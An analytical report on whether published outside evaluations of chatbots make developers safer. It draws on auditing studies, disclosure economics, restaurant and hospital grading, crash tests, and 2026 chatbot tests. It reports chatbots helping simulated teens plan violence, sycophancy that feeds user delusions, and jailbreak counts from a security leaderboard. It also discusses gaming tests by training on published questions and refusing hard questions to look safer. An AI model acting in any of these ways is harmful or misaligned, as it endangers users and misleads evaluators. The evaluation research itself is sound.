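# Independent public evaluation of widely used chatbots: how far it changes what AI developers do

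## What independent public evaluation is and how it could change a developer

In an independent public evaluation of a chatbot, people outside the company that makes it test the product or grade the company, then publish the results with the product or company named. University groups, newspapers, charities, commercial testers and government institutes all produce such evaluations of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and their rivals. Most of these evaluators hope the developer will respond to the published result by making the product safer. Whether that happens involves three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others: is the test sound, did the developer react, and did the product become safer?

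Much of the older literature calls this work auditing. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. They require only that the assessors work separately from the engineers who built the system, so another team at the same company can count. That definition is too loose for someone deciding whether to believe a published score. Under a stricter definition, an independent evaluator tests a system without being part of the company that made it. Even then, the degree of independence depends on who pays, who grants access and who controls publication.

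*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields from nursing homes to financial accounts and warns against trusting the label "third party." When the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences, the audit may work no differently from a company checking itself. The paper cites a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm they audited.

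### Outputs and practices, before release and after

Some evaluators send a chatbot prompts, collect its replies and grade them. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), for example, tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers on subjects such as self-harm and unsafe medical advice. In about half of the conversations, an added instruction told the chatbot that its user was between 13 and 17. University researchers, journalists and consumer or child-safety groups do much of this work.

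Other evaluators, mainly non-profit groups, grade the company. Their scorecards record, for example, whether a developer publishes its safety tests or has a written plan for dangerous capabilities. A company can do well on a scorecard and badly on output tests, for example if its chatbot gives bad medical advice, and the reverse can also happen.

Anyone with an account can test a model after its release, but before then only the developer has it, so an outsider needs the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to give access. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* distinguishes outside researchers' work on released models from the testing that companies arrange before release with experts they select. Those experts often come from specialist organizations such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, or from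 government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it puts summaries of such tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers typically opt in to outside evaluations or commission and pay for them, and that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies.

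An evaluator who works with a developer's consent can see more than a customer can, but has less control over the assessment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. An evaluator working without consent can decide alone what to publish, but sees only what a customer sees. Most outside assessments still rely on public products and information, which Brundage and colleagues call "valuable but insufficient."

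### The product and the model behind it

A deployed chatbot combines a model with hidden instructions, filters, tools and an app, and the public uses all of these together. Researchers often prefer the API, the programming interface through which software reaches a model, because it lets them run thousands of prompts cheaply, but it can leave out much of what the company has added to the model.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions, five times each, to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat website between March and May 2026. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and answered more consistently. Rankings carried over only partly, with an average correlation between API and website rankings of 0.52, where 1 means the same order and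 0 means no relation. The widest gap came on a test of whether a chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API. Adding approximate copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API prompts barely changed the typical accuracy gap, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4, counting differences in either direction. The researchers could not confirm that the website and API ran exactly the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap.

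A chatbot can behave better or worse through its API than in its app, so evaluators can't correct API results by a fixed amount. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user drifted into delusion, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. By their graders' measure, GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. The study had only 56 conversations, so the sizes of these differences are rough, but the change in direction is reason enough to test the app itself. *SAFE-Teen* tested its 18 chatbots through APIs, so its results are only indirect evidence about the apps teenagers use.

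Developers also test their own products, often with skill, but they choose the tests. Kalkar and colleagues say that the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the evaluating, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret it. Under those conditions, even an accurate figure can mislead. A company can test a model before adding safeguards, to show what the model could do, or afterwards, to show what the safeguards stop. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, which accompanies a March 2025 paper, found that most companies reported only one of the two. Hiring an outsider does not necessarily help. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, commissioned an audit, set its scope and handled the publicity. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and never independently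 evaluated the company's models or data.

### The case for publishing

Advocates of publication start from this weakness in self-assessment. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organization Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves," according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) grants that some self-evaluations are sophisticated and commendably open, but still compares them to accounts that a company audits for itself. An outside result gives readers something to compare with the company's figure, but only if they can see it. The 2024 essay *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that public accountability depends on the evaluator's freedom to publish.

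Publication also lets a parent or a hospital compare chatbots, because one evaluator can put them all through the same questions. They cannot do this with companies' own safety reports if each company picked different tests. Publication gives journalists and legislators facts they could not easily gather themselves. Raji and colleagues credit outside scrutiny of algorithms with congressional hearings, successful lawsuits and products that companies withdrew or redesigned, but their examples predate the chatbots and concern systems such as online advertising and tenant screening.

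Public evaluation could also reward careful developers, who spend money on safety that customers cannot see. If a published score makes that work visible, the company can win business with it. Raji and colleagues make a related argument for a public registry of audit results, which they think would give companies a market incentive to correct their behavior. This argument assumes more than the one about self-assessment, where a correction is worth having if a single reader learns the truth from it. For a developer to be rewarded, many buyers must notice a score, believe it and choose by it.

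### From a test to less harm

Publishing an evaluation makes people safer only if the test is sound, an audience notices the result, the developer gains or loses by it and changes the product in response, and the change reduces harm.

In an invented example, a consumer group writes 200 questions of the kind parents ask about fever medicine, each stating the child's weight and the doses already given. Testers type the questions into the app of a chatbot called Fennel. In 60 replies, or 30 percent, Fennel recommends more medicine than the label allows.

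The group's figure may be wrong. Its questions may be odder than the ones people really ask, or Fennel's answers may vary from day to day. Grading is another known source of error. In the delusion study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders' scores for individual behaviors correlated at only 0.41. The group could trust its figure more if pharmacists who did not know which chatbot wrote each reply gave similar grades, and if another team using new questions also found about 30 percent.

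The group then has to publish while the result still applies. A contract may give the company a veto over publication, or the group may leave Fennel's name out after a lawyer's letter. Delay is also a problem, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators reassess whenever a company deploys an updated version. The group has met this requirement if it publishes a dated report that names Fennel, its version and the method while parents can still open that version.

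The report may go unnoticed after it is published online. Birhane and colleagues found that external auditors are easy to ignore because they struggle for legitimacy and visibility. A download count is weak evidence that people have noticed the report. A newspaper story that reports the 30 percent figure correctly would be better evidence, as would a survey showing that Fennel's users have heard of the problem.

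Notice still has to turn into a cost or a gain, and audiences differ a good deal in what they can do:

- Users can switch, but a parent who mostly asks Fennel for recipes has little reason to. Cancelled accounts would be the sign.
- Business buyers have more weight. A hospital group buys thousands of accounts at once and can write a dosing standard into its contract.
- Investors may expect lawsuits or lost sales and value the company lower.
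- Staff can use the report to win an argument with their managers, or resign over it. Outsiders may learn of this only from leaked or disclosed messages.
- The press seldom costs a company money directly. Reporters carry the result to everyone else.
- Legislators can hold hearings and write rules, and a bill or a letter that cites the test leaves a clear trace.
- Courts can award damages, and a published warning makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance.

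The developer could also see what it would gain by improving if a rival with four bad replies in 200 won the hospital's contract. The process stops at this step when the people who care about the result have no power over the company. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis in its tools, only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

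A company under pressure can also respond without fixing the problem. It can dispute the method, or train Fennel on the 200 published questions without improving its answers to others. Some companies use a test to promote themselves. Raji and colleagues note that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy under a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union, but left the legal challenges to its collection of faces unanswered. The remedy is to retest the chatbot in the app with questions the company has not seen. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, and it took recurring audits to reveal that it had not stopped.

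A real drop in bad answers may not reduce the number of poisoned children. Fennel might now refuse every question about medicine, leading parents to turn to a worse source, or hardly any parents might have asked it such questions in the first place. Checking this last link requires evidence from outside the chatbot, such as calls to poison centers or dosing errors among Fennel's users. A score can also improve but remain poor. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behavior as GPT-4o, yet Kirgis and colleagues still counted nearly one instance of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement) per reply.

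If each of the six links held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Real links are not independent, and some can be skipped. For example, an engineer at Fennel's developer may read the report and fix the fault that week, without any customer, reporter or senator being involved.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

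Three months later the group retests Fennel with new questions and finds 20 bad replies in 200, so the rate has fallen from 30 percent to 10. The report may have caused the drop, but there are other possible causes. The developer could have replaced the whole model for commercial reasons, or a lawsuit could have prompted a fix before the report came out.

Suppose the group had also tested a second chatbot without publishing the results, and its bad replies fell from 56 to 24 out of 200, or from 28 percent to 12. Fennel improved by 20 percentage points and the second chatbot by 16, which leaves 4 points that publication could explain. With 200 independent questions in each test, the standard error of that difference, roughly the size of error to expect from chance alone, is about 5.5 points, so the 4 points could easily be due to chance. The comparison can also understate the effect of publication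 if the second developer read about Fennel and fixed its own product.

Chatbots' behavior does change this much for reasons that outsiders cannot see. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with an earlier project's August results from the same endpoint. In August bad behaviors outnumbered good ones roughly ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed. An evaluator who had published a warning in September would have looked very effective. The same researchers point out that GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o followed a public backlash and major lawsuits, and they infer that company policy can influence such behavior. That seems right, but the order of events doesn't show how much of the improvement came from any published test and how much from the press stories, the lawsuits or ordinary work on a new model. A company document that gave the test as the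 reason for a change would be much stronger evidence, as would an improvement in the one fault that the report had publicized while similar faults stayed the same.

### Which audits have had effects

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and work by selected newsrooms, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and regulators, looking for documented consequences. Only some of the audits had led to any accountability. Journalists had the most effect. Work by ProPublica and The Markup preceded changes at large technology companies and helped inspire a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. The effects of academic studies were often unclear, with exceptions such as Gender Shades, an audit of commercial facial analysis products. Auditors were more effective when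 they named a target and made specific demands. It seemed to matter less whether they worked before or after release, or inside or outside the company.

The ranking warrants some caution. The survey compares a broad sample of academic papers with two newsrooms that the researchers picked for their prominence, and newsrooms become prominent partly because their stories have effects. The researchers also counted consequences broadly, including media coverage, and could not observe what companies would have done without the audit. Nearly all the academic studies predate ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022. Evidence from older fields is also mixed. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which food businesses complied better once authorities had to disclose inspection results, and others that found similar schemes ineffective.

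## What theory and graded industries say about publishing quality

Evaluators publish scores because they don't expect developers to do it, but economic theory suggests developers might. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will voluntarily publish its quality, because buyers read silence as a bad sign. If this effect, called unraveling, worked for chatbots, users could learn nearly as much from a developer's silence as from a test. In practice it seldom works fully, and the reasons it falls short indicate when outside grading can help.

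### How silence collapses

Suppose five developers sell chatbots with safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a scale everyone understands. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it for free, with proof that nobody can fake. Users know the five scores but not which developer has which. They will pay more for a chatbot they believe is safer, so each developer wants users' estimate of its score to be as high as possible.

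If all five developers stay silent, users assume each is average, which is 50. The developers at 70 and 90 gain by publishing, so they publish. Users can now tell that a silent developer is at 10, 30 or 50, so their estimate falls to 30. The developer at 50 now gains by publishing too, and once it publishes, the estimate falls to 20.

| Round | Still silent | Users' estimate of a silent developer | Who then publishes |
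|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 2 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | nobody |

The developer at 10 can stay silent, since users have already worked out its quality. The rounds are steps in an argument and need not take any time, so developers that can think them through will publish on the first day.

This process depends on users lowering their estimates of developers that stay silent. If users instead keep assuming that a silent developer scores 50, the developers at 70 and 90 still publish, but those at 10 and 30 stay silent and have reputations 40 and 20 points better than they deserve. The process can stop even if only some users are this trusting. If half of them always assume 50 and the other half reason correctly, the average estimate of a silent developer in round 3 is 35, so the developer at 30 does better by not publishing.

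The cost of publishing can also stop the process. If publishing costs the equivalent of 15 points, the developers at 90 and 70 are left with 75 and 55, which still beats the 50 they would get by staying silent. In the next round, the developer at 50 is left with 35, which beats 30. But the developer at 30 would be left with 15, less than the 20 it gets by staying silent alongside the worst developer, so two of the five never publish. This outcome still depends on users' expectations. If users had assumed from the start that any silent developer was at 10, the developer at 30 would have published, because 15 beats 10.

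### Which conditions chatbots meet

*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) lists the conditions behind the classical result: publishing must be free, a third party must be able to verify the claim, and buyers must be willing to pay for quality and assume the worst of any seller that withholds information about it. Later theorists have explained incomplete disclosure by relaxing conditions like these: buyers may not understand the information, sellers may not know their own quality, and publishing may expose a seller to lawsuits.

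Chatbots don't fully meet most of these conditions. They have no common safety scale because developers choose their own tests, though outsiders can check a claim about a released chatbot by testing it themselves. Developers know more about their products than users do, but nobody can test every conversation, and a developer that has never looked for a fault has no result to hide. So a developer's silence about a hazard may mean a bad result or no result at all.

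Another difficulty is that unraveling can only reveal the kinds of quality that buyers want. A parent will pay for a chatbot that gives safe advice about a child's medicine, but a user who wants help writing a fraudulent email will not pay extra for one that refuses, and the victim of the fraud isn't a customer.

The weakest condition is probably that users mark down a developer for withholding a test result. To do so, they have to know that the test exists and that other developers have published their results. Few people who download an app will know this. A hospital's purchasing department might, and it can also demand the missing result. The fee for a test is small for a large developer, but a bad result may later be used against it in court, and a detailed one may show attackers what works. Developers weigh the same risks when they decide whether to accept outside testing before release.

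Food manufacturers behaved much as one would expect from these gaps. Bederson and colleagues cite research on salad dressings sold before a 1990 US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Many low-fat dressings had a label, but most of the fattier ones did not. Fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, so a shopper could guess that one was fatty, but not how fatty. Bederson and colleagues say disclosure is typically incomplete until a government requires it or threatens to.

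### Voluntary grades in Maricopa County

Maricopa County in Arizona came unusually close to meeting the theory's conditions. County inspectors visit every restaurant unannounced twice a year. From October 2011, the inspector began each routine visit by asking whether the manager wanted a letter grade, from A to D, which the county would post online. Posting was free, and the county vouched for the result. If the manager declined, the county's website listed the restaurant as "not participating" but still showed every violation and the chart for converting violations into a grade, so a determined diner could work out the hidden grade.

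Bederson and colleagues analyzed inspections up to March 2013 and found that only 58 percent led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that declined to post, 49 percent would have received an A. Better restaurants generally posted more often, as the theory predicts. The share that posted was 66 percent at A level, 49 percent at B and 30 percent at C or D. But the pattern reversed among the A restaurants. At their latest inspection, 60 percent of those with no violations had agreed to post, compared with 67 percent of those with one to three minor violations.

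The researchers favor countersignaling as the explanation for the reversal, meaning that the best sellers stay silent to set themselves apart from the merely good. A brilliant job candidate may not mention her grades because she expects a glowing reference and because middling candidates mention theirs. A-grade restaurants with better Yelp reviews and better inspection histories were less likely to post their grades, which fits this explanation.

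The reversal is interesting but small, at seven percentage points. It matters more that about four in ten inspections led to no posted grade, even though posting was free. Some of the likely reasons are mundane. Managers had to decide before they knew the result, the default was no grade, and the researchers could find local news coverage only from around the time the scheme began. If free, certified grades did not lead to full disclosure in Maricopa, safety results for chatbots are unlikely to. Users also cannot safely assume that a missing result is a bad one, since a famous developer may skip a test because it thinks its reputation is enough. The theory also poorly explains why developers cluster in the middle of one transparency ranking, which a later section covers.

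### Compulsory grades in Los Angeles

When sellers are reluctant to disclose their quality, a government can grade all of them and make them display the result. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Cities within the county could decide when to adopt it, so for several months some restaurants had to display their cards while others could choose whether to.

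The best-known study of the policy, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B. Scores might have risen only because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors do not control. They concluded that the cards had cut hospitalizations for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

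Their design used two comparisons. One was the rest of California, in case foodborne illness was changing everywhere. The other was digestive disorders unrelated to food, in case Los Angeles hospitals were admitting fewer patients of every kind. With F for the change in foodborne admissions and D for the change in other digestive admissions, the logic is

effect = (F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere).

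The calculation gives the effect of the cards only if nothing else changed foodborne illness in Los Angeles without also changing it elsewhere. According to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019), the decline of a salmonella outbreak in Southern California also reduced illness there. Jin and Leslie had hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report, which far outnumber hospital stays. The longer series showed that the outbreak, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks recorded in California, peaked around 1994. It apparently came mainly from one large egg ranch. Egg producers then tightened their safety practices, and infections were still falling when Los Angeles introduced its cards.

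The decline also occurred in neighboring counties, which introduced no new grade cards. Salmonella cases fell by 41 percent in Orange County in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had adopted grading in 1998, and the estimated effects were as large as those for Los Angeles.

They also found that the model wrongly assumed foodborne and other digestive admissions had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Foodborne admissions fell by about 17 percent (a change of −0.19 in logarithms) both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 and 0.09 in logarithms, respectively. With these figures, the formula above gives an effect close to zero. Jin and Leslie's model instead used a single average of about −0.05 for both kinds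 of admission in the comparison counties, which makes the estimated effect −0.28, or about 24 percent fewer admissions.

The result also depends on the comparison group. When that group was all of California, correcting the model shrank the estimated reduction but did not eliminate it. The reduction was no longer statistically significant once Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that the original study had left out.

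In their reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Jin and Leslie maintained that hospitalizations had fallen relative to the rest of California. They found a pronounced fall relative to central and Northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested this may be because the Los Angeles rule also improved hygiene in neighboring counties.

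Two of the critics answered this in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019). Foodborne illness fell equally across a region of 55,000 square miles within the first quarter of 1998, continuing a decline that had begun in 1994. A benefit from grading should have appeared in Los Angeles first and built up slowly, because inspectors reached each of its more than 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie also accepted that estimates from the corrected model were more trustworthy.

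The critics' argument is stronger because the outbreak explains both the timing and the geography, though spillovers are possible. A randomized trial also supports their view. King County, which includes Seattle, introduced its restaurant ratings in random order, and Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2018), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, found no appreciable effect on foodborne illness. The trial had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction, so it could easily have missed a much smaller one.

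The evidence from New York City is more favorable. In *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. They call this an association because the city also changed its inspection schedule, fines and training. In another analysis, infections fell almost as fast in the surrounding counties as in the city (7.5 percent a year against 8.8). That could be because commuters ate in cleaner city restaurants, or because of some regional cause, as in Los Angeles.

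Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so restaurants may well have reacted to the cards, despite little good evidence that diners became safer. Without the hospital result, it is also harder to rule out that inspectors had simply become more lenient. By the time anyone checked that result, nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading, and people had cited the result in 61 percent of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

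### What a score leaves out

Even a grade that no seller can avoid covers only part of what the seller does. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, so if the employer pays more for measured results, the worker shifts effort toward them. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary. Schools that pay teachers by pupils' test scores face this problem, because teachers also have to encourage curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

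The same can happen inside a developer. A hypothetical company has 18 safety engineers. Nine work on replies about self-harm, for which an outside group is about to publish scores, and nine work on long conversations that feed users' delusions, which nobody scores. A team of n engineers prevents 10√n harmful replies per million, so each extra engineer prevents fewer than the one before. Each team prevents 30, for a total of 60. Once the scores appear, the company moves seven engineers to the self-harm team, which now has 16 engineers and prevents 40. The other team, with two engineers, prevents about 14. The public sees an improvement on self-harm, but the total prevented has fallen from 60 to about 54.

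If the company had hired seven new engineers instead, the total would have risen to 70. Some fixes also help with more than one problem, as when a model that is better at recognizing a distressed user does better in both kinds of conversation. The theory therefore doesn't imply that safety scores must backfire, but it does suggest that faults with a published score will improve faster than similar faults without one, and that neglect becomes more likely as more money depends on the score. An evaluator can check for these effects by tracking a few faults without announcing them.

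### Hospitals that chose their patients

Hospitals could also improve their numbers by operating on healthier patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly heart patients to compare these states with others. They found that the report cards led surgeons and hospitals to favor healthier patients for surgery. Patients also ended up in hospitals better suited to their condition, but on balance treatment cost more and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

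A hospital's death rate can improve while patients do worse. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1 percent die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10 percent die. Its expected death rate is 2.8 percent. If it turns away ten of the sick patients, the rate falls to 2.0 percent without any surgeon operating better. But if 20 percent of those turned away die without surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 people rise from 2.8 to 3.8. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that the adjustment misses.

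A chatbot can select its cases by refusing to answer. If evaluators grade only the answers given, a chatbot that declines the hardest medical questions will look safer, much as the hospital did. Evaluators also have to report refusals and judge whether each one left the user better or worse off.

### Crash tests

Car ratings have a better record. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s, and in 1994 Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration compared them with real head-on collisions between cars of similar weight. Drivers of cars with good scores were 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor scores. This suggests that the test was sound, but it doesn't show that publishing the results made cars safer.

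The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, provides better evidence on that point. In 2012 it began publishing ratings for crashes in which only the front corner of a car hits an obstacle, and it tested only the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 the Institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side, and only one performed well enough for the top rating.

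The difference between the driver's and passenger sides is strong evidence that the ratings changed the cars. A lawsuit, a new material or a general interest in safety would probably have improved both sides. The difference is also a clear example of the neglect that Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts. Manufacturers had some excuse, since every car has a driver but not always a front passenger. The Institute had also encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that was quicker. The Institute began rating the passenger side in 2017.

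Crash-test ratings don't account for all of the long decline in road deaths, because governments also required seat belts and airbags. But the front-corner test had a documented effect on car design, while the hospitalization data can't establish a comparable effect for restaurant grades.

### What separates success from failure

Crash-test scores track harm more closely than restaurant inspection scores do. A crash test measures the forces on a dummy in a collision much like those that kill people. A hygiene inspection records the state of a kitchen on one day, and Firestone and Hedberg concede that researchers don't understand well how inspection results relate to illness. Some chatbot tests measure the harm almost directly, as when an evaluator asks about a child's medicine and sees the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose. Others are less direct. A rating for flattery is a poor guide to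 how many users will become dependent on a chatbot over a year.

Carmakers also can't pick easy crashes for a test that someone else runs. Hospitals could pick easy patients, while chatbots can refuse hard questions and developers can train them on any questions that are public. Using new questions and counting refusals would make chatbot evaluations more like crash tests in this respect.

Stability is a larger problem, because a developer can change a chatbot overnight, whereas cars on the road stay much like the one that was crash-tested. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which school grades moved house prices in the short term, but the effect faded because chance made the grades fluctuate too much. A chatbot score that jumps between versions could lose attention in the same way. Unlike a carmaker, though, a developer can correct a fault for every user at once, without waiting for people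 to replace the product.

The effect of grades also depends on whether people notice them. In a survey 18 months after New York's restaurant grades began, 81 percent of adults had seen the grade cards, and 88 percent of those said they considered them when choosing where to eat. People may exaggerate how much they use a grade, but they can at least see the card in the window before they sit down. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which nursing-home report cards led patients to choose better homes, though the effect was minimal. Chatbot users seldom see any grade when they open an app. Evaluators can grade all the leading chatbots without permission, so developers can't avoid grades by opting out, but most of the scores appear in reports that users have to seek out.

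This evidence suggests that a published score is most likely to make a chatbot safer when it covers a specific kind of dangerous reply, uses questions that developers haven't seen, and is measured again after each update. Broad ratings of whether a chatbot is "safe" look more like hygiene grades, which may change behavior without much effect on harm.

### Insurers and business buyers as readers

Ordinary users may never pay close attention to safety scores, but Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, look to insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors to do it for them. They argue that some businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they can't measure its risks, and that standardized disclosures would help these businesses, and the firms that insure or finance them, to price those risks. A developer with a safer product could then earn more from it.

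In one model, the value of an AI investment is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (a measure of uncertainty), and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital group expects a chatbot to save it $10 million, with a standard deviation of $8 million, and λ is 0.5. The chatbot is then worth $6 million to the group. If a trusted evaluation halves the standard deviation, the value rises to $8 million, even though the expected savings haven't changed. The group therefore has a reason to prefer a chatbot with good outside tests and to pay more for it.

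Professional buyers of this kind could also cause some of the unraveling that ordinary users would not. An insurer that sees no test result can assume the worst, as the theory requires, and set its premium to match. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give an example from commercial property, where rising premiums led owners in areas prone to natural disasters to install new roofs and make other improvements.

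The argument is weaker where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. The paper acknowledges that E(X) covers the buyer's own returns and leaves out damage to other people unless somebody deliberately includes it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also note that many companies rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could produce claims across industries at once, and that buyers underestimate risk when enthusiasm for AI is high. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Their case studies of property, Zoom, the Apollo program and the BP oil spill illustrate the incentives but don't show that any chatbot developer has responded to them. Even a well-informed insurer would push a developer to fix only the faults that lead to claims. It would have a reason to care if a hospital's chatbot gave a patient a wrong dose, because the hospital may have to pay for it, but not if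 a parent at home got the same advice.

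## Published tests of chatbots and what they can show

Insurers and parents who act on a published score rely on the test behind it. The best-known tests of 2026 came from two campaign groups, a research non-profit, a commercial security company and the audit office of the US Congress. The testers imitated different kinds of users and counted different failures, so readers can't compare their figures directly.

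### Whom the testers imitate

In March the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate, and the broadcaster CNN reported how ten chatbots had answered users who seemed to be planning violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. They hinted at the user's motives, for example with racist remarks. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives the main results. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity helped in all of its replies and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most of theirs. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

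The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reported that the ten chatbots discouraged violence in 12 percent of cases overall. Claude did so in 76 percent. If the overall figure weights every chatbot equally, the other nine averaged about 5 percent.

Because the testers made the user's intentions fairly plain, a company can't easily excuse a helpful reply as a misunderstanding. But the figures are rates per test reply and don't show how often real teenagers get such help. A reporter at Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but thought them limited in scope and statistical rigor. Ars Technica, in a passage that Bearing Arms (2026) quotes, reported that several of the companies said they had made safety changes since the tests, which took place in November and December 2025. NDTV reported that CCDH was unsure how Claude would do in a new test because Anthropic had since dropped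 a safety pledge.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a non-profit that fights antisemitism, tested six models by imitating average users rather than people with bad intentions. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with the models between August and October 2025 and published their ranking on January 28. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* (2026) lists scores of 80 out of 100 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst when asked to summarize a document, so including more summaries would probably have lowered the scores. ADL wants companies to use the index as a roadmap, and one of its staff told JNS that technology companies had begun to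 work on antisemitism in social media only "after the horse had left the barn."

For the security leaderboard it launched in July, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. It counted an attack only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, which would make it reusable. FAR.AI found 448 such attacks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A working attack cost about $58 to find on Grok and $278 on Gemini, and FAR.AI put the cost above $14,200 on the other two. These prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's own tools. FAR.AI says it wants to let buyers and policymakers compare safeguards that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

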